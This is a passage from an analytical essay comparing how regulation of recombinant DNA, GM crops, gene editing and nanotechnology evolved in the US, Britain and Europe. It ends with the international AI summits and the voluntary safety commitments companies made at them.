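The other source was an experiment by NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. They put the virus's complete DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. If cloning could turn a harmless bacterium into a carrier of viral disease, this experiment should have shown it. Mice that received bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) did not become infected. Some constructions with two copies joined end to end in a virus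 that attacks bacteria did infect mice after injection, but much less efficiently than polyoma itself.

European scientists ran a similar test on mouse cells in culture and found that none of the cloned DNA was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most of it was much less infectious. Both tests used one virus, so they reveal little about a cloned toxin or hormone.

If evidence drove the relaxation, each rule should have loosened after someone tested the hazard it addressed. The dates for K12 fit well. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith presented experiments at Asilomar that suggested K12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. The Falmouth workshop followed in 1977, and the rules for K12 eased at the end of 1978.

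NIH's December 1978 guidelines on cloning animal virus DNA rested mainly on expert reasoning, because the experimental results were published later. In January 1978, virologists from seven countries met at Ascot in England and concluded that cloning viral DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky. NIH adopted their recommendations with few changes. Rowe and Martin, who had helped to organize the Ascot meeting, published their results in March 1979, although colleagues may have heard early findings before then. The European results came later still. The experts' reasoning was sensible, and the experiments largely bore it out, but Wright is right that the decision-makers had not resolved the uncertainty.

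There is also plenty of evidence of competition. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) describe the role of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists. When the Americans called for a pause in 1974, some Europeans suspected them of trying to keep the technique for themselves. In February 1976, before any of the main hazard tests, EMBO's advisory committee decided that rules did not need to be stricter than the forthcoming American guidelines.

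By late 1977 the pressure had shifted toward looser rules, and Europe and the United States each came to cite the other's rules as a reason to loosen its own. France had drafted looser rules and allowed an experiment with viral DNA at the third containment level, when American scientists would have needed the fourth. EMBO's John Tooze pressed for looser rules at an NIH hearing that December, and American newspapers reported that Europeans were already doing work that American rules delayed. Once NIH had relaxed its guidelines, EMBO's committee urged European governments to match them, because stricter rules would put their biologists at a disadvantage.

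Industry also had access to officials. Wright cites minutes of an October 1978 meeting between the department that oversaw NIH and the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, held two months before the revised guidelines. The meeting doesn't prove that industry influenced the revision, but it gives her account a plausible mechanism. The second round of relaxation, from 1980, also coincided with a commercial boom. That year the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living microbe, and Congress made it easier for universities to patent government-funded research.

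Individual scientists often gave both kinds of reason at once. By the autumn of 1977 some of those who had called for the 1974 pause were opposing legislation, arguing that K12 could not become dangerous and that regulation would delay medical advances. They may have been sincere on both points, and the lower estimate of the hazard alone could have changed their minds. But they also wanted to get on with their work, so their testimony is weaker evidence than that of the infectious disease specialists at Falmouth, who had less to gain.

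Evidence probably made relaxing the rules defensible, while competition affected how quickly the relaxation came and how far it preceded the experiments. In the decades since, nobody has accidentally created an epidemic pathogen with the technique. This suggests that the later, lower estimate of the hazard was correct, but it doesn't show why people acted on that estimate in 1978.

This episode is ambiguous evidence for the framing claim. The talk shifted from hazards toward benefits and foreign competition in 1977 and 1978, and the rules loosened soon afterward, as the claim predicts. But the estimated hazard fell in the same two years, which could also explain the looser rules. The original harm-first frame may also have mattered because it was narrow. Asilomar had never treated ownership, ethics or public consent as reasons for control, so little of the case for control remained once experts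 were satisfied that K12 would not cause an epidemic.

### Britain's rules and its trade unionists

Britain had the same worries in 1975 but wrote different rules. A working party under Robert Williams, director of the Public Health Laboratory Service, published a code of practice in summer 1976 and recommended a national board, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), to review experiments.

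| | United States, 1976–1978 | Britain, 1976–1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of precautions | Guidelines list types of experiment and the containment each needs | GMAG advises on each proposal |
| Physical containment | Less strict | Stricter |
| Biological containment | Detailed requirements | Less detailed |
| Legal force | A condition of federal grants | A voluntary code, then a legal duty to notify the authorities from August 1978 |
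| Members of the main committee | Mostly scientists | Scientists, industry staff, trade union nominees and public representatives |

The first 13 members of GMAG included staff of two large companies, Beecham and ICI (Hansard, 1976). The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, nominated four of the employee representatives who joined later. Technicians and cleaners would be the first to catch an escaped microbe, so the unions treated genetic engineering partly as a workplace safety issue.

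The two countries had the same scientific papers, and several of the same scientists advised both, yet their rules differed for about two years. This counts against the idea that evidence alone determines regulation, and in that respect supports Wright. The comparison is also one of the more useful ones for separating the effects of participation and framing, because both countries started with a harm-first frame but differed in who sat on their committees.

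However, union seats can't explain the stricter British code, because the Williams working party, which drew up its demanding physical containment rules, had no union members. The minister responsible told Parliament that the government had left out both union and management representatives because it wanted a small group of experts, although it promised to consult both sides (Hansard 1975). Recent British experience probably mattered more. Smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, and in 1974 Parliament had passed a broad law on health and safety at work. Consultation may have given the unions some influence over the code, but we can't tell how much from the membership lists.

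Once GMAG was running, commercial secrecy limited the unions' role for a time. In December 1977 the group agreed to a six-month trial in which only members who had signed a declaration of confidentiality and had no conflicting interest would see proposals that applicants considered commercially sensitive. The union nominees abstained from the vote, and Hansard (1978) records that they had not signed by 20 January. By 1 March three of the four had signed and helped discuss confidential proposals, according to Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation* (1978). The Ascot meeting on viruses took place between those two dates, and its organizers did not invite GMAG, so the workers' membership of the group gave them little influence over the standard that scientists settled there.

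British and American rules converged after 1978, as both moved most experiments to lower containment, but they used different methods. Britain's GMAG adopted a scheme devised by the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner, which multiplied three estimates: the chance that an escaped organism would reach a vulnerable part of the body, how strongly the foreign DNA would work there, and how much damage its product could do. In a hypothetical case where each estimate was one in a thousand, the combined score would be one in a billion, and the experiment would need few precautions. EMBO's committee advised other countries against copying the scheme and preferred the American categories.

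The union nominees kept their seats during this convergence. Wright attributes the convergence to pressure for deregulation and worry about international competitiveness, which overcame the unions' reservations. New evidence could also have persuaded the unions. Because the evidence and these pressures reached both countries at about the same time, comparing the countries can't separate their effects.

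When the government abolished GMAG in 1984, it said that the hazards were "less than had been feared" and that industry had begun to use the technique on a large scale (Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*). The first is a reason for fewer controls, but large-scale use could be a reason for more. The replacement committee reported to the Health and Safety Commission, which had union and employer members, so workers still had a formal voice in the looser system.

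The comparison covers only two countries, which also differed in law, union strength and recent accidents, so it can't show that wider participation caused stricter rules. It does show that wider participation and stricter rules can coexist for a while, and that participation alone did not keep the rules in place.

### Public members on the American committee

The United States gave lay people a larger role in overseeing genetic engineering just as it relaxed the rules. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, asked NIH to add lay members, including a lay chairman, to its advisory committee, which had at first been mostly scientists. Fredrickson agreed but doubted that lay members could judge the technical questions. The new chairman was Ray Thornton, a former congressman.

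The guidelines loosened in December 1978 and again from 1980, even with public members on the larger committee, which suggests that those members did not make the rules stricter. The National Library of Medicine reports that Fredrickson came to support the larger committee because it eased the political tension around the research. Lay members may have made it easier to relax the rules, because critics could no longer say that scientists alone had approved the changes.

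There is a small sign of an effect in the other direction. In 1980 and 1981 some scientists, including organizers of Asilomar, proposed abolishing the committee and making the guidelines voluntary. Thornton and Fredrickson kept the committee and kept the guidelines mandatory, but relaxed their content further. The strongest proposals for ending control came from the scientists who had first called for it, though we can't know what an all-scientist committee would have done.

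In *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, Russell (1984) studied more than thirty countries and eleven international organizations and found that scientists generally kept the dominant say over safeguards despite the political controversy. The British and American lay members therefore joined a process that experts still largely ran.

### The transatlantic split over GM crops

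In the 1980s companies began to engineer crops, which meant releasing modified organisms on purpose. By then the United States and Europe were presenting the technology differently. In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided responsibility among existing agencies. In 1990 the European Community adopted one directive on using modified microbes in laboratories and factories and another on releasing modified organisms into the environment. A stricter directive replaced the second in 2001.

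| | United States, 1986 | European Community, 1990 | European Union, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Protect health and the environment without holding back a young industry | Protect health and the environment, and align national laws in a single market | The same, with precaution as an explicit principle |
| Lead department | White House science office | The European Commission's environment department | The European Commission's environment department |
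| Who had a say | Federal agencies, and the public through comments on a draft | National governments and the European Parliament, with biotechnology firms organizing late | The same institutions, after several governments had blocked approvals |
| Main controls | Existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests | A risk assessment and official consent before each release or sale | Also ten-year limits on consents, monitoring after sale, and public consultation |

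The American framework rested on the idea that a product's hazards depend on the product itself, not on how it was made. A tomato with an added gene should therefore face the same law as any other tomato. Accordingly, the Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that most foods from modified plants needed no special approval, and invited companies to consult it voluntarily. The Department of Agriculture required permits for field trials, but later required only notice for many of them. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated crops that make their own insecticide. The agencies did not always agree. Fredrickson notes that in 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend the committee that coordinated them until the committee was reformed.

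European law regulated organisms because they had been genetically modified, even if the results were ordinary. Anyone who wanted to release or sell one had to assess its risks and obtain consent first. This made the European rules stricter in timing and scope. It also made them harder to repeal on the basis of evidence, because ten years of safe use of one modified maize would not remove the duty to assess the next.

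The United States stressed a young industry and relied on existing laws, while the European Community stressed health and the environment and created new duties. This is the clearest match between framing and regulation in the history of genetic engineering. Differences in evidence can't explain the gap, since both governments had the same field trials. The scare over mad cow disease can't explain the 1990 directives either, because the British government announced a probable link to human deaths only in 1996. The scare may well explain the tightening in 2001, along with the arrival of American modified soybeans in European shops from 1996. By 1999 enough governments were blocking approvals that no new modified crop reached the European market until 2004.

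The effect of framing is still hard to separate from the choice of department. The White House science office had a remit to support research and industry, and President Reagan's administration was cutting regulation in many fields. The European Commission put its environment officials in charge, although its research department, which favored lighter rules, had also sought the lead. Denmark had passed a strict law in 1986, and the Commission wanted common rules before national ones divided the market. An environment department is likely to put hazards first and to write strict rules, whether or not it publishes a harm-first document.

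European aims were also mixed. The 1990 directives were partly a trade measure, and the Commission was funding biotechnology research throughout. British ministers favoured GM crops and held a national debate on them in 2003, but European law still applied, so their support did not settle the outcome.

### Gene editing

Newer techniques change an organism's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding DNA from another species. Breeders could get some of the same results with older methods, but they would need more time and luck. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that the law on genetically modified organisms covers organisms altered with these newer techniques. The EU, British and US governments then argued for lighter rules, openly putting the benefits first.

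After a public consultation in 2022, the European Commission proposed a new regulation on gene-edited plants in July 2023. It argued that science had outpaced the old framework and that new rules could support innovation and competitiveness while keeping high safety standards. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025 and adopted it on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the older rules cover these plants.

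Parliament announced the vote under the headline *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Jessica Polfjärd, the member who steered the law through Parliament, said "we have chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security" (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). By contrast, an article in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

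The regulation divides plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) lists the controls for each category.

| Control | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | Officials verify that the plant meets the criteria | Full risk assessment and authorization |
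| Labels | On seed bags only | Full labeling and traceability |
| National bans on growing it | No | Yes |
| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned |
| Emergency measures if a serious risk appears | Yes | Yes |

For category 1 plants, the regulation removes food labels and the safety assessment, the most important control. It keeps a public database, so farmers and researchers can still find out which varieties are in category 1. At Parliament's request, the category excludes plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides. These traits are behind much of the environmental argument over GM crops, so a benefit-first law kept controls where the older objections had been strongest. The regulation also requires officials to monitor how the plants affect sustainability, which provides some check on the promised benefits.

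The evidence had changed too. In 2020 the European Food Safety Authority found no new hazards from targeted changes to a plant's existing DNA, compared with conventional breeding. European consumers and farmers also had two decades of experience with imported GM feed. The looser rule therefore followed both a change in framing and a lower estimate of the hazard, as the American rule had in 1978.

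England acted earlier. In his first speech as prime minister, in July 2019, Boris Johnson promised to free British bioscience from the rules on genetic modification. After the UK left the European Union, the government consulted the public in 2021, and 87 percent of the individuals who responded wanted to keep regulating gene-edited organisms as genetically modified ones. People who answer such consultations tend to feel strongly, so the figure doesn't measure general opinion, but the government had heard the objection. Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in 2023, and regulations for plants followed in 2025.

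According to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), the English rules treat precision-bred plants much as the European regulation treats category 1. Developers must notify the government, which publishes a register, and the food safety regulator must authorize food and feed before sale. English law does not exclude herbicide-tolerant plants and requires no special label on seed or food. Unlike the European regulation, it also provides a framework for animals. The rules for organisms with genes from other species did not change, and the Act does not apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Shops in Scotland and Wales may sell precision-bred products, but farmers there may not grow them, and Northern Ireland currently allows neither sale nor cultivation.

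In the United States, President Trump ordered agencies in June 2019 to streamline their rules on agricultural biotechnology, presenting this as help for farmers and innovation. The Department of Agriculture issued a rule in May 2020 that exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and let developers decide for themselves whether their plant qualified. Farming and environmental groups sued. In December 2024 a federal judge in California annulled the whole rule, finding that the department had not adequately justified it.

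The annulment shows how an agency's legal mandate can limit a benefit-first policy even after a government has adopted it. American agencies must give reasons that fit the statute and the evidence, and enthusiasm for innovation is not enough. However, the judge did not write a stricter rule, and the department returned to its older regulations, which apply mainly when a developer has used DNA from an organism that could harm plants. A plant edited without such DNA can fall outside them.

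## Nanotechnology rules since 2000

While Europe and the United States were disputing GM crops, American officials were planning a large nanotechnology research program and hoped to avoid a similar backlash. They presented the technology as a source of growth and national leadership, and Congress soon wrote public involvement into the program's founding law. Nanotechnology is the clearest case of a benefit-first program in which the government promised from the beginning to listen to public concerns, though binding rules came much later.

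Nanomaterials are substances engineered to have at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Size can affect toxicity because smaller particles have more surface per gram to react with living tissue, and some can reach parts of the body that larger particles of the same substance cannot.

### The American program

President Clinton's government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across federal agencies. According to *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006), federal funding rose from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004, and President George W. Bush's government backed the program even more strongly than Clinton's. Business leaders told Congress that Japan, the EU, Russia, Korea and China were becoming serious competitors.

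The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) gave the program a legal basis and listed eleven activities. Fisher and Mahajan count seven on research and training, three on American leadership, competitiveness and getting products to market faster, and one on society.

That last clause, which is unusually detailed, requires the program to ensure that people consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns while the technology is being developed, and it mentions the possibility of artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. The program must fund research on these concerns, combine it with the technical research as far as possible, and hold regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels.

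However, the clause gave the public little power. The council that runs the program must consider the panels' suggestions but doesn't have to follow them or explain why it hasn't. The Act also created an advisory panel, whose members come mainly from universities and industry. Nothing in the Act lets an agency test, restrict or ban a material. Fisher and Mahajan point out that the word "considered" leaves unclear who does the considering and with what authority, and that an instruction to speed up deployment is hard to reconcile with an instruction to reflect.

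Some of the interest in public concerns was commercial. Six days after the president signed the Act, Philip Bond, a senior official at the Department of Commerce, said that the government had to deal with legitimate ethical and societal issues early "as a business proposition". The president's science adviser, John Marburger, called the clause "heavy machinery" and took it as a sign of Congress's extraordinary interest. But the House Science Committee had rejected an amendment that would have reserved at least 5 percent of the money for research on societal and ethical implications.

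The budget was also lopsided. The Act authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates most industrial chemicals, was to get $24.8 million of that, or 0.7 percent. This understates spending on safety, because other agencies studied it too. Agencies across the program reported spending $37.7 million on health and safety research in 2006, about 3 percent of the program's total. The Government Accountability Office found that about a fifth of that $37.7 million went to projects that were not mainly about risk, many of them on using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. By 2010 the reported share for health and safety research had risen to about 5 percent.

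The framing has changed little since. The Act's funding authorizations for agencies ended with fiscal year 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, but the Act is still law and funding has continued, totaling nearly $47 billion since 2001 (including the 2026 request). The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) lists five goals, starting with American leadership and commercialization. The fourth covers public engagement and worker training, and the fifth is responsible development. The 2026 request was $1.45 billion, about a third less than the $2.2 billion President Biden requested for 2025.

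### The British academies and the hazards

In 2003 the British government asked two national academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, to study nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, came out in July 2004. Despite its even-handed title, most of its recommendations start from possible harm. The academies asked which particles could get into people or the environment, who would be exposed to them first, and whether existing law would cover them.

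The working group concluded that most nanotechnology raised no new safety problem and that the concern was with free particles, which can escape, rather than particles fixed inside a product. Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist in the group, describes its reasoning in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), a collection of 28 people's reflections on the group's report. Little was known about how such particles affect cells, so the group relied on analogies. Long, thin carbon nanotubes resembled asbestos fibers, and rounder particles resembled air pollution.

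The academies recommended that regulators treat the nanoparticle form of a chemical as a new substance. They wanted an independent scientific committee to assess nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products, and they wanted labels to list those ingredients. They also wanted to prohibit the release of free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until scientists knew more. They did not support the moratorium that some campaigners wanted.

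Seaton thinks the report calmed the debate and that commercial development then "proceeded apace". If he is right, an inquiry that focused on harm helped the industry. The government welcomed the report but provided almost no new money for the research it recommended. Seaton had been less keen than his colleagues on a large research budget, because he ranked a theoretical risk from nanoparticles well below pandemics or an aging population. By 2009, people had released free nanoparticles to treat soil or groundwater at 45 sites around the world.

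### Voluntary reporting

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic did not know which nanomaterials companies were making, or what those companies knew about the materials, so they decided to ask.

Britain's environment department, Defra, ran a voluntary reporting scheme from September 2006 to September 2008. Defra (2009) says the scheme was meant to build up evidence for a better-informed debate about which controls were appropriate. Defra had sent its proposal to more than 120 organizations and received 37 replies, 15 of them from industry. The Royal Society and its sister academy broadly supported the scheme, provided it did not delay research on health and the environment.

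*DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that the scheme had received nine submissions by October 2007, seven from industry and two from academics. Government advisers asked for clearer guidance to increase participation, but seven months later the total was still nine. It finished at 13. *UK Creates List of Nano Stakeholders* (Bergeson, 2013) reports that the Environment Agency contacted 268 organizations in 2012–13, and 66 confirmed that they made, used or distributed nanomaterials in Britain. This suggests that many potential participants had stayed away from the scheme. The industry had probably grown by then, though, so the 13 and the 66 aren't strictly comparable.

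The American scheme began in January 2008. EPA asked companies for information they already had in the basic part, and for help producing new test data in the in-depth part. It contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly. By December 2008, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies and associations had submitted information on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part.

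The coverage of EPA's voluntary reporting program depends on whether one counts chemicals or materials. Titanium dioxide with 10-nanometer particles and titanium dioxide with 20-nanometer particles are two materials but one chemical. EPA estimated that 91 chemicals were probably on sale in nanoscale form. Companies had submitted information on 28 of these, but only 15 of the submissions concerned commercial production, and the rest were for research. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) puts the program's coverage of materials at less than 10 percent of more than 1,000.

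The content of the submissions was a bigger problem than the coverage. Most companies described their materials, uses and precautions, but very few sent studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Many also claimed confidentiality for part of what they sent, which limited what EPA could publish. Based on the interim results, EPA called the program a success but acknowledged that many of the gaps in safety data remained.

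In Britain, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended in 2008 that reporting on nanomaterials become mandatory. The UK Government (2009) preferred a revised voluntary scheme and promised to reconsider if industry didn't respond. It also rejected a legal duty for companies to report suspected risks. A main argument was that there was no evidence of actual harm from nanomaterials, but the government had set up the existing voluntary scheme partly to collect evidence about hazards, and had received 13 responses. A voluntary scheme that few companies join is unlikely to produce the evidence needed to justify a compulsory one.

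### The binding rules

Four binding measures followed, three of them European.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU cosmetics law (adopted 2009, fully applied 2013) | Anyone selling cosmetics with insoluble nanomaterials | Label the ingredient "nano"; notify the European Commission six months before sale, with safety data | One type of product |
| French register (2013) | Anyone making, importing or distributing at least 100 grams a year | Declare the substance, amount and uses every year | No safety testing |
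| US reporting rule (2017) | Manufacturers, importers and processors of certain nanoscale chemicals | Report once what they already know | No new tests; small firms exempt |
| Changes to EU chemicals law (2020) | Makers and importers of at least one tonne of a substance a year | Describe its nanoscale forms and assess their safety | Smaller quantities |

Three of the four rules involve some check before sale, at least for new products. The French register only collects information for regulators to use later.

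The cosmetics law has the strictest timing rules. Nanoscale colorants, preservatives and sunscreen filters need explicit approval. Companies may sell products with other nanomaterials six months after notifying the Commission unless it steps in, which can take a long time. In March 2024 the Commission banned a dozen nanomaterials from cosmetics, including forms of gold, platinum, copper and silver, after its scientific advisers raised safety concerns. The ban took full effect in November 2025, more than twelve years after companies first had to notify such ingredients.

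France's mandatory register drew far more responses than Britain's voluntary scheme, which received 13 submissions in two years. Companies in France filed more than 3,400 declarations in the first year, covering about 500,000 tonnes of material. Every firm in a supply chain has to declare, so the number of declarations overstates the number of different materials. But when the French food and environmental safety agency reviewed the register in 2020, it found much of the information too incomplete to use for assessing risks. The maximum fine is €3,000, plus €300 for each day of delay, which is little for a large manufacturer.

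In the US, a 2009 EPA report raised the possibility of using the agency's legal powers to collect data. EPA opened the file for a rule in 2010 but did not publish it, as *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), until eight days before President Obama left office. Under the rule, companies must report production volumes, uses, exposure and any existing safety studies, and must report new nanoscale forms 135 days before they start making them. The Trump administration delayed the rule by three months but kept it. EPA does not appear to have published an evaluation of what it learned.

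The reform of the EU's main chemicals law, known as REACH, took even longer. In 2009 the British government expected an expert group to finish its work on nanomaterials in 2012. The Commission was still having options studied in 2014, when the consultants Matrix Insight delivered *A Study to support the Impact Assessment of relevant regulatory options*. The Commission adopted the changes in December 2018, and they applied from January 2020. Soon afterwards, the European Chemicals Agency complained that companies had registered nanoscale forms for only a small fraction of the substances it expected.

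The one-tonne threshold remained, although the Royal Commission had wanted a lower one for nanomaterials and the British government had agreed that it was a limitation. Weight is a poor guide to how much of a nanomaterial can react. A solid cube one centimeter across has a surface of 6 square centimeters. If it is cut into cubes 10 nanometers across, its weight stays the same but its surface grows a millionfold, to 600 square meters. A company could make 900 kilograms of such a powder every year without registering it.

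Britain kept these European rules on cosmetics and chemicals after it left the EU, but it never made its own reporting scheme compulsory. The UK Government's *The Use of Metal and Non-metal Nanomaterials in Consumer Products* (2024) found that a growing number of consumer products contain nanomaterials, which makes people more likely to be exposed to them.

### Why the controls came late

The United States and the European Union introduced nanotechnology in similar terms but regulated it at different speeds, so the opening frame alone does not predict the outcome. The US government launched the technology as an economic opportunity, spent billions on it, and did not require reports from manufacturers until 2017, which fits the framing claim. The European Commission's 2004 nanotechnology strategy was also largely about keeping up with competitors, and it called for public investment to triple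 by 2010. Like the American program, it discussed safety and public concerns as well. Yet the EU adopted binding rules on cosmetics eight years before the US reporting rule.

The academies' report is awkward for the claim in the other direction, because Britain had the most prominent harm-focused inquiry of the period and its government still chose voluntary reporting and kept it. One reply is that the government never adopted the academies' frame. The science and innovation minister chaired the ministerial group on nanotechnology, and the government's overall aim in 2009 was to realize the benefits while controlling the risks "appropriately". An advisory report comes without inspectors or a budget, so its frame may affect regulation only if a ministry adopts it.

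The European Parliament seems to have been decisive in getting rules on nanomaterials adopted in Europe. In 2008 the Commission concluded that existing law covered the risks of nanomaterials in principle. Parliament disagreed, and in April 2009 it asked for a review of all the relevant laws. Ministers also had to negotiate the cosmetics law with Parliament, which pressed for the provisions on nanomaterials. Parliament was the kind of second venue that Baumgartner and Jones describe, where critics of a policy can get a hearing. The US Congress could have played the same role but never passed a law to control nanomaterials.

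Existing chemicals law explains some of the gap. American law identifies a chemical by its molecular structure, so nanoscale silver counts as ordinary silver, which was already on the market and needed no review. EPA treated carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, so it could demand tests or limit exposure before anyone sold them. The United States was fairly strict with some nanomaterials long before 2017. REACH, which took effect in 2007, was a better starting point for nanoscale versions of familiar chemicals because it makes companies responsible for showing that their substances are safe. But chemicals law can't explain why EPA asked companies to report voluntarily in 2008, since Congress had given it the power to demand reports in 1976.

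The voluntary schemes failed because companies were reluctant to share data. A company that submitted a worrying study would attract questions that its silent competitors avoided, and might reveal to them what it was making. It also got nothing in return. The Royal Commission had suggested some immunity from prosecution for companies that reported risks early, but the British government refused. Reluctance doesn't explain the difference between countries, though. French companies were presumably no less reluctant than British ones, but they filed thousands of declarations once the law required it.

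Finally, no disaster had been linked to nanotechnology. Andrew Maynard, a former official in the American program, wrote in 2009 that nanotechnologies had "had a fairly easy ride so far" and that nobody had died yet. The closest thing to an accident happened in Germany in 2006, when around a hundred people reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles, and concern faded. Most of the public never paid attention. Xenos, Becker and colleagues observed in *Stimulating Upstream Engagement* that neither controversy nor major policy activity had changed this.

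The lack of an accident probably slowed regulation everywhere and may best explain why no country has required a license for nanomaterials in general. It can't explain why Europe regulated first, because Europe had no accident either. Laboratory evidence was sometimes enough to prompt regulation there. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white food coloring that contains some nanoscale particles, safe to eat, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it from food the following year. British regulators reviewed the evidence, found it less convincing and left the coloring on sale.

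## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments introduced nanotechnology as an opportunity and dealt with its hazards later, but with advanced AI they started from the hazards and moved toward the opportunities over four international summits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France followed with the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

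None of the four summits produced a binding rule, so this section compares what governments and companies promised to do, by when, and who would check.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Safety | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Action | Impact |
| Who signed the main text | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
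| What companies promised | Some published safety policies at Britain's request | Risk thresholds, testing and published frameworks | No new joint safety pledge | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages |

### What governments signed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is better described as harm-first than benefit-first, although it opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI and reaches the risks only in its third paragraph. The summit's name and all the work planned in the declaration concern danger. The body contains "risk" or "risks" 18 times and "safe" or "safety" 15 times, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

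The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, who included the United States and China, agreed to identify shared safety risks, build national policies based on those risks and support a research network on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These promises were soft, qualified five times by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the only date in the text is 2024, when the signatories planned to meet again.

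The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists its endorsers as 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. For most of the initiatives, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a playbook on training workers, governments only "take note", a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without committing to it. Under one of its seven themes, "Secure and Trusted AI", the declaration does recognize the importance of security and mentions industry-led measures as part of the answer.

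The words "safe" and "safety" gradually disappeared from the summits' documents. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an online compilation of these documents, counts 82 uses for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and none for New Delhi. These totals are rough, because the compilation pools several documents for the earlier summits and its count for New Delhi misses the word "open-source".

The unfinished work on "red lines" for AI is better evidence than the word counts. In Seoul, governments and companies agreed that the Paris summit would define these lines, meaning levels of risk that would require precautions internationally, as TVC News recounts, but Paris did not define them. The Paris statement, which The Wire reports that 61 countries backed, set priorities such as reducing digital divides and making AI sustainable. It still included "safe" in a list of seven desirable qualities. Anthropic,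 a leading American AI company, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### The Seoul company pledges

The most specific promises of the series came from companies. Twenty of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen in time for the Seoul summit and four later. Each company promised to:

- decide what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and assess whether its models reach it
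- test models before and after release
- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
- hold back a model if it could not reduce the risk enough
- publish a framework explaining all this before the Paris summit.

A company might set its threshold at giving a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model could do this, and the company could not reliably block such requests, it would have to keep the model off the market. Requiring the check before release is strict, but enforcement is weak because each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and faced no penalty for ignoring the results.

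About twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025, roughly half of them in the week or so before the Paris summit. The deadline therefore seems to have led some companies to publish sooner. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in time, and Mistral, the leading French developer, was among those that published nothing.

Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is harder. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge to be transparent, which Google denied. No summit has settled such disputes, because nobody has that job. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out that the series has no secretariat and no way of tracking promises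 from one summit to the next.

In New Delhi, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI signed new, quite different commitments. They agreed to share anonymized data on how people use AI at work and to extend their testing to more languages, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy DGA Group. Neither commitment requires a company to hold back a product, and two companies still declined to sign.

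### What continued under every theme

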